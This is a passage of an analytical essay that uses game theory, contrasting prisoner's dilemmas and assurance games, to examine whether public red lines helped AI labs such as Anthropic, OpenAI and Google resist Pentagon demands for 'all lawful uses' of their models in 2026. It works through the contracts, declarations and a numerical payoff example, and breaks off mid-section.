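# Public red lines among rival AI labs: when declarations stop defection

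## Red lines, rival labs and the two games they may be playing

In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", about how the US military could use their companies' AI models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI for the permission Anthropic had withheld. The employees accused officials of dividing the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, in a passage quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Nearly a thousand employees had signed the letter when TechRadar published *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

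In disputes like this one, a *red line* is a use or condition that a lab says it will not accept at any price. Companies and their staff declare red lines in public partly to influence one another. If every lab would rather refuse a dangerous contract, and each signs only because it expects a rival to sign, then a believable announcement could let them all refuse. The employees' sentence depends on this assumption about the labs. The assumption holds for only some rivalries, and game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, explains the difference fairly precisely.

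### Who chooses what

Each lab's executives can *Refuse*, which means rejecting the contract unless it keeps the red line, or *Sign*, which means accepting it without the red line. A lab that refuses may still be willing to do military work, since Anthropic objected to two uses and not to having the military as a customer. A lab *defects* when it signs a contract that crosses a red line its rivals are keeping.

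The buyer, here the Pentagon, wants at least one capable supplier to sign without conditions. It bargains with each lab separately, so neither lab sees the other's talks. Employees don't sign these contracts, but they can say publicly what they want and cause problems for an employer who ignores them.

In the simplest case there are two labs, A and B, and each chooses once without seeing the other's choice. That leaves four possible outcomes, and everything turns on the order in which a lab's executives rank them. Two orders matter most:

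| Outcome, as lab A sees it | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| A signs, B refuses | best | second |
| Both refuse | second | best |
| Both sign | third | third |
| A refuses, B signs | worst | worst |

The two preference orders differ only in the top two places. In both games, the worst outcome for a lab is to refuse alone, because it loses the contract and the use it objected to goes ahead on a rival's model. The labs would also rather all refuse than all sign. If its rivals all refused, a lab in a *prisoner's dilemma* would take the contract, while a lab in an *assurance game* would still rather keep the red line, perhaps because its executives think the use dangerous or expect to lose staff over it.

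The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. The assurance game is also called the *stag hunt*. Two hunters can catch a stag together, and either can catch a rabbit alone, but a hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases rabbits gets nothing.

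### One equilibrium or two

In the prisoner's dilemma, if Lab B refuses to sign, Lab A gets its best outcome by signing and its second-best by refusing. If B signs, A gets its third-best outcome by signing and its worst by refusing. Signing is therefore A's *dominant* choice, meaning that it is better for A whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both sign and get their third-best outcome, although both would have got their second-best if both had refused.

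In the assurance game A cannot settle the matter so quickly. If B refuses, A does best to refuse; if B signs, A does best to sign. The right choice depends entirely on what A expects of B. (Some versions of the game swap the second and third places in the table. That changes nothing here, because A never has to choose between those two outcomes: B's choice decides which of them is on offer.)

An *equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player gains by departing alone. The prisoner's dilemma has one, in which both labs sign. Joint refusal is not an equilibrium because either lab would gain by signing, and a lab that refuses alone would also gain by signing. The assurance game has two equilibria, joint refusal and joint signing. A lab that abandons joint refusal drops from its best outcome to its second-best, and a lab that abandons joint signing drops from its third-best to its worst.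 The mixed outcomes are not equilibria because either lab would gain by switching to match the other.

In the assurance game, joint signing can oddly persist even when all the labs dislike it, and a buyer can exploit this. The New York Times' *How Civil Society Can Beat Trumpism* describes the same pattern in politics, where a would-be authoritarian rewards friends and punishes opponents until everyone complies because they expect everyone else to. A coalition can also sustain itself if its members expect each other to hold together, as long as they resist threats and offers from whoever is trying to break it.

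It is also not enough for each side to know what the other wants. *Co-ordinated contributions*, a text from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), explains that a player may know that the other would prefer joint cooperation and still fear that the other will not cooperate. It treats this as a real problem of trust, but adds that a probability of cooperation well short of certainty may be enough.

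### What a declaration has to do

Suppose lab A's executives learn for certain that B will refuse. In an assurance game, they no longer have a reason to sign, because they would have signed only to avoid refusing alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, they have as much reason to sign as before, and they now know they can get their best outcome, the contract without competition.

The employees' claim about the Pentagon's strategy holds if the labs are in an assurance game. In that game, a buyer who wants signatures has good reason to keep each lab from learning that the other intends to refuse. In a prisoner's dilemma, both labs would sign even if the buyer told each the truth about its rival. The executives may talk about their fear that a rival will give in, but in this second game removing that fear would not change what they do.

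Even in an assurance game, knowing a rival's position helps a lab hold its red line only if the rival plans to refuse. A lab that learns its rival is about to sign will sign too, and sooner than if it hadn't known. The employees were betting that "where the others stand" meant refusing to sign.

A declaration therefore has to do different things in the two games. In an assurance game, it must give the rival enough confidence that the speaker will refuse. In a prisoner's dilemma, information alone doesn't help, so the declaration has to change the payoffs, for instance by making a lab that breaks its word face resignations or a contractual penalty. The change only has to make each lab prefer both refusing to signing alone, even if refusing isn't the better choice in every case. That turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which the labs still have to assure each other that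 they will refuse.

People who write about AI often cite the prisoner's dilemma without checking what distinguishes it from an assurance game. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the label to the question of whether labs should slow the development of more powerful models, because everyone might be safer slowing together, while a lab or country that slowed alone risked defeat. Both halves of that description fit an assurance game equally well. The two games differ in whether a lab would still want to race if all its rivals had stopped, which the description leaves out.

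Other writers do make the comparison, but they disagree. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work) as a prisoner's dilemma, then disputes that framing. It argues that racing is riskier and less rewarding than its advocates suppose, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that the type of game depends on how likely the winner is to lose control of its own AI. When that risk is low, winning alone is better than a joint pause, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. As the risk rises, winning becomes less attractive and the game becomes a stag hunt. Neither side then wants to cheat on a partner who complies, so the hard part of an agreement is verification and assurance.

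The essay's comparison with nuclear weapons is useful because the same weapon appears in both games. Building bombs is a prisoner's dilemma, since a country that arms alone can take what it likes from its neighbour. Firing them is a stag hunt when both sides can retaliate, because neither wants to strike a rival who holds back, but each would rather strike than wait if it expects an attack. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, likewise classifies races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. In one of its prisoner's dilemmas, two rival states decide whether to limit autonomous strike drones, and a state that continues alone gains a decisive edge. A Pentagon contract about autonomous weapons has elements of both games, and its subject matter does not determine which one the suppliers are playing. A defence minister may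 want that edge over an enemy, but that does not mean a software company wants the corresponding edge over another software company.

### More than two labs

The economist Amartya Sen drew the distinction for groups of any size in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967), a paper on how much a society should save for the future. In the *isolation paradox*, a prisoner's dilemma with many players, each person does better by not contributing, whatever the others do, although everyone would prefer universal contribution to none. In the *assurance problem*, each person wants to contribute if all the others do, but not otherwise.

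Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, restates the two games using γ, the share of players who cooperate, and u(C, γ) and u(D, γ), what a player gets from cooperating and from defecting at that share. In both games u(D, γ) is greater than u(C, γ) whenever γ is below 1, so defecting is the better choice as long as anyone else defects. The games differ only at γ = 1, where defecting is still the better choice in the isolation paradox, but in the assurance problem u(C, 1) is greater than u(D, 1), so cooperating becomes the best reply.

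For AI labs this is a demanding condition. The Pentagon had possible suppliers besides Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and in January 2026 it had announced that it would also contract for Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI. On Sen's strict definition, even a fully credible promise among three labs gives none of them a reason to refuse while a fourth is willing to sign a contract. Actual labs are probably less exacting. A lab may only need to know that the rivals whose models could replace its own will refuse. But the buyer needs only one adequate substitute, and a declaration that leaves out the lab supplying it may not reassure any of the others.

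Hammond also considers how to turn an isolation paradox into an assurance problem. First, players could get some satisfaction from cooperating. Second, the rule itself could gain force as more people keep it, or acquire a reputation over a series of similar choices. Hammond sees a problem with the second method in a large population, where one person's conduct barely changes the share who comply, so defection may well stay dominant. This problem matters less among three or four labs, where a single defection is impossible to overlook if it becomes public.

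### Knowing, and knowing that the others know

"Know where the others stand" can mean more than one thing. A fact is *mutual knowledge* in a group when everyone in the group knows it. It is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If K(A) means "every player knows A", mutual knowledge of A requires only K(A), while common knowledge requires K(A), K(K(A)), K(K(K(A))) and so on.

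The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the gap with a class of students who each arrive knowing that the instructor will be late. The fact is mutual knowledge, yet each student may think that nobody else has heard. When one of them mentions it aloud, the students learn nothing new about the instructor, but everyone now knows that the others know too.

The extra levels matter because a lab usually learns what another lab prefers, not what it has decided. If Google knew for a fact that OpenAI *would* refuse, the first level would be enough. But suppose each lab would refuse if the other did, and each has heard privately of the other's preference. Google's executives still have to predict what OpenAI will do, which depends on what OpenAI expects of Google. If they suspect that OpenAI has not heard about Google's preference, they should expect OpenAI to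 sign as a precaution, and then Google's best reply is to sign too. If they find out that OpenAI has heard, they can still wonder whether OpenAI knows that they have found out. Doubt at any level can lead both labs to sign even though both wanted to refuse.

The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969), although according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Morris Friedell had treated it mathematically two years earlier. Lewis did not require anyone to think through an infinite series of beliefs. In his account, the players need a public state of affairs, such as an announcement they all hear, that gives each of them reason to believe the fact in question and to believe that the others have the same evidence. Each further belief in the series is one they would have reason to hold if they considered it. Lewis later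 regretted the word "knowledge", because what a group believes in this way may be false. Labs could all be confident that a rival will refuse to sign, and confident that the others are confident too, yet the rival could still sign the next morning.

In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann gave a different definition, based on the situations that each player cannot tell apart. A chain starts at the true situation, and each step moves to another that some player cannot distinguish from the last. A fact is common knowledge only if it holds in every situation that such a chain can reach. A private message easily fails this test. If the sender cannot tell whether it arrived, a chain can reach a situation in which the recipient knows nothing.

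Common knowledge can concern payoffs or intentions. A RAND model of the race to artificial general intelligence suggests that incentives will favour acceleration until coordination rests on common knowledge of the global risks, which is knowledge about payoffs. The letter from Google and OpenAI staff concerned intentions, and was first-hand evidence only of what its signatories intended. Executives at each company could learn from it what some employees of both companies wanted, but they had to predict which contract the other company's executives would accept. Axios treated it as an open question whether the signatories could get their own employers to adopt Anthropic's limits.

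## The Pentagon contracts of 2026: who declared what, and who signed

OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon the day after its employees' letter appeared, and Google signed one two months later. Whether fear of a rival drove either decision depends partly on what each company had said by then and how much of it the others could have known. Some of this information became public only months later, in court filings and in contracts that journalists sued to obtain.

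### From the January memo to the February ultimatum

In July 2025 the main AI labs, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for the armed forces, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Anthropic was the first of them to put its models on classified networks. Its usage policy for the military had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but only as a term of contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

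In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, exchanged emails and draft clauses for three months from 4 December.

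Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon (which the administration now calls the Department of War), extended the demand to every supplier on 9 January 2026. His memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into any contract for AI services. It also required models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and told programme managers to build systems with components they could replace quickly. A lab that read the memo could see that it would soon face the same clause as Anthropic, and that the Pentagon wanted to be able to replace any supplier that objected.

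By mid-February, rivals also knew what Anthropic wanted. In a January essay, Amodei had called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments. He discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February, and press reports citing unnamed sources described the negotiations. Rivals could not yet know whether Anthropic would hold out under a serious threat.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had "never raised" them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses, and threatened to designate it a supply chain risk if it did not. That label bars a company from supplying defence systems. He would also stop other agencies and the Pentagon's partners from working with Anthropic. Alternatively, he might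 use the Defense Production Act to declare Claude essential to national security and compel Anthropic to supply it without restrictions.

Hegseth's remark about the other vendors was a private claim from the one party negotiating with all of them, and Anthropic could not check it on the spot. It may have been true, since xAI agreed to the Pentagon's terms at about this time, and a company can oppose a use of its models for years without raising it with a customer. But the rivals could not confirm or correct a remark they hadn't heard. The public account comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, who described the meeting in evidence for the later lawsuit.

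### Three declarations in one day

On Thursday 26 February, Amodei publicly refused. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for the two red lines. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle, and argued that the law had not caught up with what AI can do. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and a powerful model could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. A promise to stay within the law would therefore not have met his objection.

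Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human, on grounds of reliability. He thought they might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current models were not dependable enough to run them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving the models' reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted. This red line could presumably move as the technology improved.

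He also accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and promised to help with the handover. Anyone at OpenAI or Google who read the statement learned that Anthropic would rather lose the contract than sign, and that the Pentagon might soon need a replacement for Claude.

The employees' letter came out the same day. Its signatories asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to "put aside their differences and stand together to continue to refuse" permission for the two uses. Both companies were in talks with the Pentagon, so they might not keep refusing. The signatories also explained what a letter could add to private conversations, writing that it "serves to create shared understanding and solidarity" (quoted by the blogger Manton Reece, 2026).

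The open letter's organisers had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. They verified that each signatory was a current employee but let people withhold their names from the public, and about half did. Readers could therefore have some confidence in the count but couldn't tell how senior many of the signatories were.

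The number of signatures rose quickly. By 5:30 p.m. Pacific time on the Thursday, Axios found more than 160 from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI. Engadget soon reported over 450, almost 400 of them from Google. The total was nearly 900 when Fortune (2026) covered the employees' support for Anthropic in court on 10 March. The signatories were still a small part of both workforces. The almost 400 from Google were about 0.2% of the nearly 200,000 employees at its parent company, Alphabet.

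Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to his staff that evening. The Wall Street Journal first reported the memo, and Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* quoted it at length. Altman called the dispute "an issue for the whole industry" and said OpenAI had long opposed using AI for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. He added a third red line, that humans should stay involved in high-stakes automated decisions.

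In the same memo, Altman said he wanted a deal for OpenAI that covered "any use except those which are unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments", and he gave domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons as examples of excluded uses. So OpenAI hoped to keep its red lines partly by relying on the law and partly by running its models only in data centres, where they could not be installed on a weapon. Much of the early coverage treated the memo as an act of solidarity. Axios noticed at once that the deal could also lead to OpenAI replacing Anthropic.

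### OpenAI signs

On Friday 27 February, at 3:47 p.m., President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Late that night, about a day after his memo, Altman announced that OpenAI had reached an agreement to put its models on the classified network, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting*. He later called the deal "definitely rushed".

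OpenAI gave its reasons the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It argued that the military needed strong AI because potential adversaries were adopting it too. OpenAI had stayed out of classified work because its safeguards weren't ready, and it now believed they were. It also wanted to ease the conflict between the government and the labs. It had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and to try to settle with Anthropic, and it opposed the supply chain designation.

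OpenAI says it kept all three red lines and that its contract has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use, including Anthropic's. The contract allows "all lawful purposes", the standard Anthropic had rejected, but also includes specific language on surveillance and weapons. OpenAI also relied heavily on running the safety software itself, in the cloud, with its own cleared staff involved. On 2 March it announced additional wording against domestic surveillance, including surveillance with commercially purchased data, the practice Amodei had singled out. In an internal memo that leaked on 4 March, Amodei called the original deal's safety arrangements "safety theater".

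Anthropic received its formal designation letter that same day, and Amodei announced in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the company would go to court. But the Pentagon was still exchanging draft contracts with the company it had just blacklisted. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft: "I think we are very close here." People at Google or OpenAI who followed the news saw a complete rupture. They could not see that the talks were continuing, or how close the two sides thought they were to agreement.

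### Google and the other suppliers

Google had less of a public position to defend because it had dropped its own prohibition on AI for weapons and surveillance in February 2025. A year later, its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, voiced support for Anthropic's stance, and more than 100 of its AI staff wrote to him asking for the same red lines, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI could learn one senior scientist's view from Dean's support, but not what Google would sign.

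At 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April, Google amended its existing Pentagon contract to cover classified work, according to a source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The news broke the next day, hours after more than 560 employees published a letter against such a deal. The agreement allowed "any lawful government purpose", according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026).

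A Google spokesperson defended the agreement as support for national security and said the company was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of AI labs and cloud companies doing such work, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* (2026) reported that the company also maintained that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. In February the employees had hoped that Google would find safety in numbers by refusing, but by April Google was citing other companies' participation to defend its agreement.

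On 1 May, the Pentagon announced the full group in a release titled *Classified Networks AI Agreements*: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The morning's version listed seven companies, and Oracle joined later that day, according to Breaking Defense (2026). xAI was included through SpaceX, which had absorbed it, according to *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The release described the purpose of all eight agreements as "lawful operational use". It mentioned no exceptions for any company, though a press release is poor evidence of what the eight contracts contain.

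Several of these companies are not direct substitutes for Anthropic. Nvidia is best known for chips, while Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle sell cloud computing. But their agreements made it easier for the Pentagon to do without any one lab. The release promised a system that "prevents AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on a single supplier.

### The Pentagon's case

Officials objected to a private company deciding how the government could use AI for national security. They said they were not asking for permission to spy on Americans, and told Axios that they had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or of rapidly deploying autonomous weapons. In an April post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Todd Blanche of the Justice Department wrote that military authority belonged to the President and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

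This is a serious argument. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut off funds, but neither voters nor soldiers choose Anthropic's chief executive. If every supplier attached its own moral conditions, commanders would have to track what they could use each weapon or program for, and perhaps ask permission in an emergency. Michael said in a court declaration that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had proposed requiring the Pentagon to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line.

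In June the White House made the concern official policy. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or prevent its use. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with temporary waivers where national security requires them. The memorandum also forbids unlawful surveillance and makes commanders responsible for protecting civil liberties. On this view, the limits on military AI should come from the law and the chain of command.

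Some of the Pentagon's fears about Anthropic proved unfounded. Michael had warned that the company might switch off or alter Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic showed, and no one disputed, that it could not access a model once the military had deployed it. OpenAI, by contrast, says it runs and updates the safety software for its classified models itself, which seems to give it more practical control than Anthropic had. The Pentagon accepted that arrangement in February, but it is unclear how the arrangement fits with the June policy.

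Amodei agreed that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that the Pentagon could take its business elsewhere. He and the Pentagon disagreed about a use that the law allows but the supplier thinks is wrong. The Pentagon answered that elected officials should decide, so anyone who finds the surveillance laws too loose should ask Congress to tighten them. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to prefer suppliers that set no conditions, but it doesn't show that a company must sell to the Pentagon or that the government may punish one that refuses.

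### What each lab could know when it chose

| Company | What it said publicly | What rivals could know at the time | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two red lines, from January; open refusal on 26 February | Its position, and from 26 February its willingness to lose the contract | Refused, then sued in March |
| xAI | No red line in press reports of its deal | That it had accepted "all lawful purposes" | Accepted in late February |
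| OpenAI | The same two red lines and a third, through a leaked memo on 26 February | That it shared the red lines and wanted a classified contract, but not the final terms | Signed on 27 February |
| Google | Support for Anthropic's position from its chief scientist; in April, a company statement against both uses without human oversight | That staff wanted red lines and that talks were under way | Signed on 27 April |
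| Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia | No red line in the Pentagon's announcement | Little before the announcement of 1 May | Agreed to "lawful operational use" |

The labs made their real choices one after another, unlike in the simple game. When OpenAI signed, it knew that Anthropic had refused and that the government had punished Anthropic for refusing. It also knew that xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, although officials did not regard xAI's Grok as a full replacement for Claude. Google then had two months to study OpenAI's deal. Neither company's decision to sign was based on a mistaken expectation that Anthropic would give in.

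OpenAI and Google could still each have feared that the other would sign. On 26 February, OpenAI's executives did not know what Google would do if OpenAI refused, and Google's executives did not know what OpenAI would do. The employees were trying to give each company that information, and they had about a day to do it. Once OpenAI had signed, Google knew its rival's position, but that gave it no reason to refuse. Google's decision in April is therefore consistent with either game.

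The labs' red lines were a poor guide to who would sign. Anthropic, OpenAI and eventually Google all said publicly, in slightly different words, that they opposed mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human control. Anthropic refused the "lawful use" standard, while OpenAI and Google accepted it. In a memo, Altman told his staff which uses OpenAI opposed and that it was seeking a contract. He did not promise that OpenAI would turn down any contract without Anthropic's explicit prohibitions, though a rival might have read the memo that way.

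### The position in December 2026

The companies that signed have since become more involved with the Pentagon. Documents that The Intercept obtained under freedom-of-information law show that OpenAI agreed in February to place engineers with military units. On 31 August the Pentagon announced that ChatGPT and Grok were joining Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). OpenAI still says it has kept its red lines, and told The Intercept in September that its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The government blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section of the February amendment before releasing it, so outsiders cannot check how much these limits depend on OpenAI's own monitoring.

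Of the four labs with 2025 contracts, only Anthropic was missing from the May list, but its break with the Pentagon was never total. During the phase-out, US Central Command used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Intercept. Anthropic's two red lines had allowed many uses in warfare. In April the company was discussing its new Mythos model with senior White House officials, and, according to news reports, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use it.

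The courts have split over the government's punishment of Anthropic. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a federal judge in California ruled for the company in August, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld a designation made under a different law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably do so.

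## How to tell which game the labs are in, and how a buyer can change it

Google signed its Pentagon contract two months after OpenAI, and a lab in either game could have done the same. We can't tell from the preference orders which game Google was in, because they leave out how much a lab gains and loses by signing. A worked example with invented numbers shows which quantities determine the game and which of them the buyer controls.

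### A contract in numbers

A buyer offers the same contract to labs A and B. It is worth v = 8 to a lab that signs alone, and if both sign, they split it and get 4 each. If either lab signs, the dangerous use goes ahead and each lab suffers a harm h = 5, which covers whatever its executives dislike about the use, from a moral objection to the chance of a public disaster. A lab that signs also suffers a loss c of its own, from departing staff and a damaged reputation. A lab that refuses while the other signs suffers a penalty r = 2, perhaps because officials hold a grudge. The units are arbitrary and measure how much the executives care about each thing, which needn't match its price in dollars.

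| Outcome for lab A | Payoff | c = 2 | c = 4 | c = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A signs, B refuses | v − h − c | 1 | −1 | −4 |
| Both sign | v/2 − h − c | −3 | −5 | −8 |
| A refuses, B signs | −h − r | −7 | −7 | −7 |

If B refuses, A gets 3 − c by signing and 0 by refusing, so it should sign when c is below 3. If B signs, A gets −1 − c by signing and −7 by refusing, so it should sign when c is below 6. A lab with c below 3 therefore signs whatever its rival does, and two such labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. Two labs with c between 3 and 6 are in an assurance game. A lab with c above 6 does best to refuse whatever its rival does, so it needs no reassurance.

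The lower boundary is v − h and the upper is v/2 + r. The lower one applies to a lab whose rival is also refusing, so it doesn't include the penalty r. The upper one doesn't include the harm h because, once B has signed, the harm happens whatever A does.

People who agree on everything in the contract can still disagree about the harm, h, and that can put them in different games. If c = 4, an executive who puts h at 5 would lose 1 by signing alone, while one who puts it at 3 would gain 1 and is in a prisoner's dilemma. Each may assume the other sees the same game.

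(Other numbers can produce another game altogether. If h and r together came to less than v/2, there would be values of c at which a lab wanted to sign if its rival refused and to refuse if its rival signed. Game theorists call this *chicken*, and in it a believable promise to refuse invites the rival to sign.)

### How sure a lab has to be

At c = 4 the labs are in an assurance game, so A's best choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to refuse. Let p be the probability A assigns to B refusing. A's expected payoff is −7(1 − p) if it refuses and −p − 5(1 − p) if it signs. The two are equal at p = 2/3, which is the *critical belief*, p*. A should refuse if p is above p* and sign if p is below it.

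The 2/3 figure follows from what A loses by guessing wrong about B. If A refuses and B signs, A is 2 worse off than if it had signed too. If A signs and B refuses, A is 1 worse off than if it had refused. A therefore has to think B is twice as likely to refuse as to sign before refusing makes sense. With the other numbers fixed, p* = (6 − c)/3, so raising c from 4 to 5 halves the critical belief to 1/3. Employees who make signing worse for their employer therefore reduce how confident it must be that a rival will refuse before it refuses too.

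The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed risk dominance as a rule for predicting which of the two equilibria people will reach. In a symmetric game like this one, a choice is *risk dominant* if it is the better reply to a rival who is equally likely to sign or refuse. At even odds, A expects −3.5 from refusing and −3 from signing, so signing is risk dominant, although both labs would be better off refusing. Refusing becomes risk dominant once c exceeds 4.5.

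Experiments support the idea behind the rule better than the rule itself. In *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020) pooled eight earlier studies in which 970 people had played assurance games without talking beforehand, then ran a new experiment in which people played sixteen such games at a time. The lower the critical belief, p*, the more often people chose the efficient action, which corresponds to refusing. In the last round of the new experiment, 97% chose it in the game with the lowest p* (about 0.24) and 9% in the game with the highest (about 0.91).

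Between those extremes the results varied widely, so a p* of 2/3 puts cooperation among the labs at risk but doesn't rule it out. One of the earlier games had the same proportions as the contract at c = 4, and nine of its ten players were choosing the efficient action by the eighth round. In the new experiment, Dal Bó and colleagues included a game with the same p* of 2/3 but different payoffs, and the share of efficient choices fell from 44% in the first round to 10% in the fifteenth. Part of the difference may come from showing players several games on one screen, since people who faced one game at a time chose the efficient action far more often.

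More labs make the problem harder. Suppose there are five, and A faces the same payoffs if any of its four rivals signs as it would if B signed. A then needs at least a two-thirds chance that all four will refuse. If each rival decides independently and refuses with probability q, all four refuse with probability q⁴, so q must be at least the fourth root of 2/3, or about 0.90, compared with two-thirds when A has only one rival. If one of the four is no more than 50% likely to refuse, A's threshold isn't met even if the other three are certain to refuse.

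The harshest assumption here is that labs decide independently. Labs read the same news and watch one another, so they may well all refuse or all give in. If they always made the same choice, a two-thirds chance that the group refuses would be enough. An event that pushes every lab towards refusing at once is therefore worth more than separate private assurances of the same strength.

### Threats and premiums

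The buyer can change several of these payoffs. The table shows lab A's payoffs under some of the buyer's options when c = 4.

| Buyer's move | Both refuse | A signs alone | A refuses alone | Both sign | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1 | −7 | −5 | Assurance, p* = 0.67 |
| Raise r from 2 to 5 | 0 | −1 | −10 | −5 | Assurance, p* = 0.83 |
| Pay a lone signer a premium of 2 | 0 | 1 | −7 | −5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
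| Fine both labs 2 if both refuse | −2 | −1 | −7 | −5 | Prisoner's dilemma |

Punishing a lone refuser is the easiest threat for a buyer to carry out, because the buyer can use another lab's model instead. In a group of five labs, raising r to 5 would raise the confidence A needs in each rival from 0.90 to about 0.96. Harsher punishment moves p* closer to 1, but p* never reaches 1, because no lab is punished when all of them refuse. This kind of threat therefore can't create a prisoner's dilemma.

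The Pentagon raised r well before its February deadline. Washington Technology's *The Pentagon says it's getting its AI providers on 'the same baseline'* (2026) reported that anonymous officials had vowed to make Anthropic "pay a price". Axios's *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) quoted a senior official as saying the Pentagon was "dead serious" about cutting Anthropic off and making the department's vendors do the same. A lab facing that threat stood to lose far more than its Pentagon contract.

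To restore the dilemma, the buyer has to make signing alone more attractive than refusing together. At c = 4 the gap is 1, so a premium above 1 for a lone signer is enough, as is a penalty above 1 on labs that refuse jointly. Smaller sums also help the buyer; for example, a premium of 0.5 leaves the labs in an assurance game but raises p* to 0.8.

A threat to punish labs for refusing together is harder to believe, because the buyer would be punishing every supplier it might need. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, named OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic as the country's "AI champions" and said "We want all four of them," according to Washington Technology. Still, the Pentagon did not make its threat against Anthropic conditional on what the others did. If OpenAI's executives believed they would get the same treatment for refusing alongside Anthropic, the threat could have put them in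 a prisoner's dilemma that hadn't existed before.

### Buying one signature to get the rest

A buyer doesn't have to pay every lab. Economists worked out why in a debate about monopolists who ask customers to promise not to buy from newcomers. Chicago School scholars argued that a monopolist couldn't profit from such promises, because each customer would want compensation for losing the chance of a lower price, and the customers' total losses would exceed the monopolist's gain.

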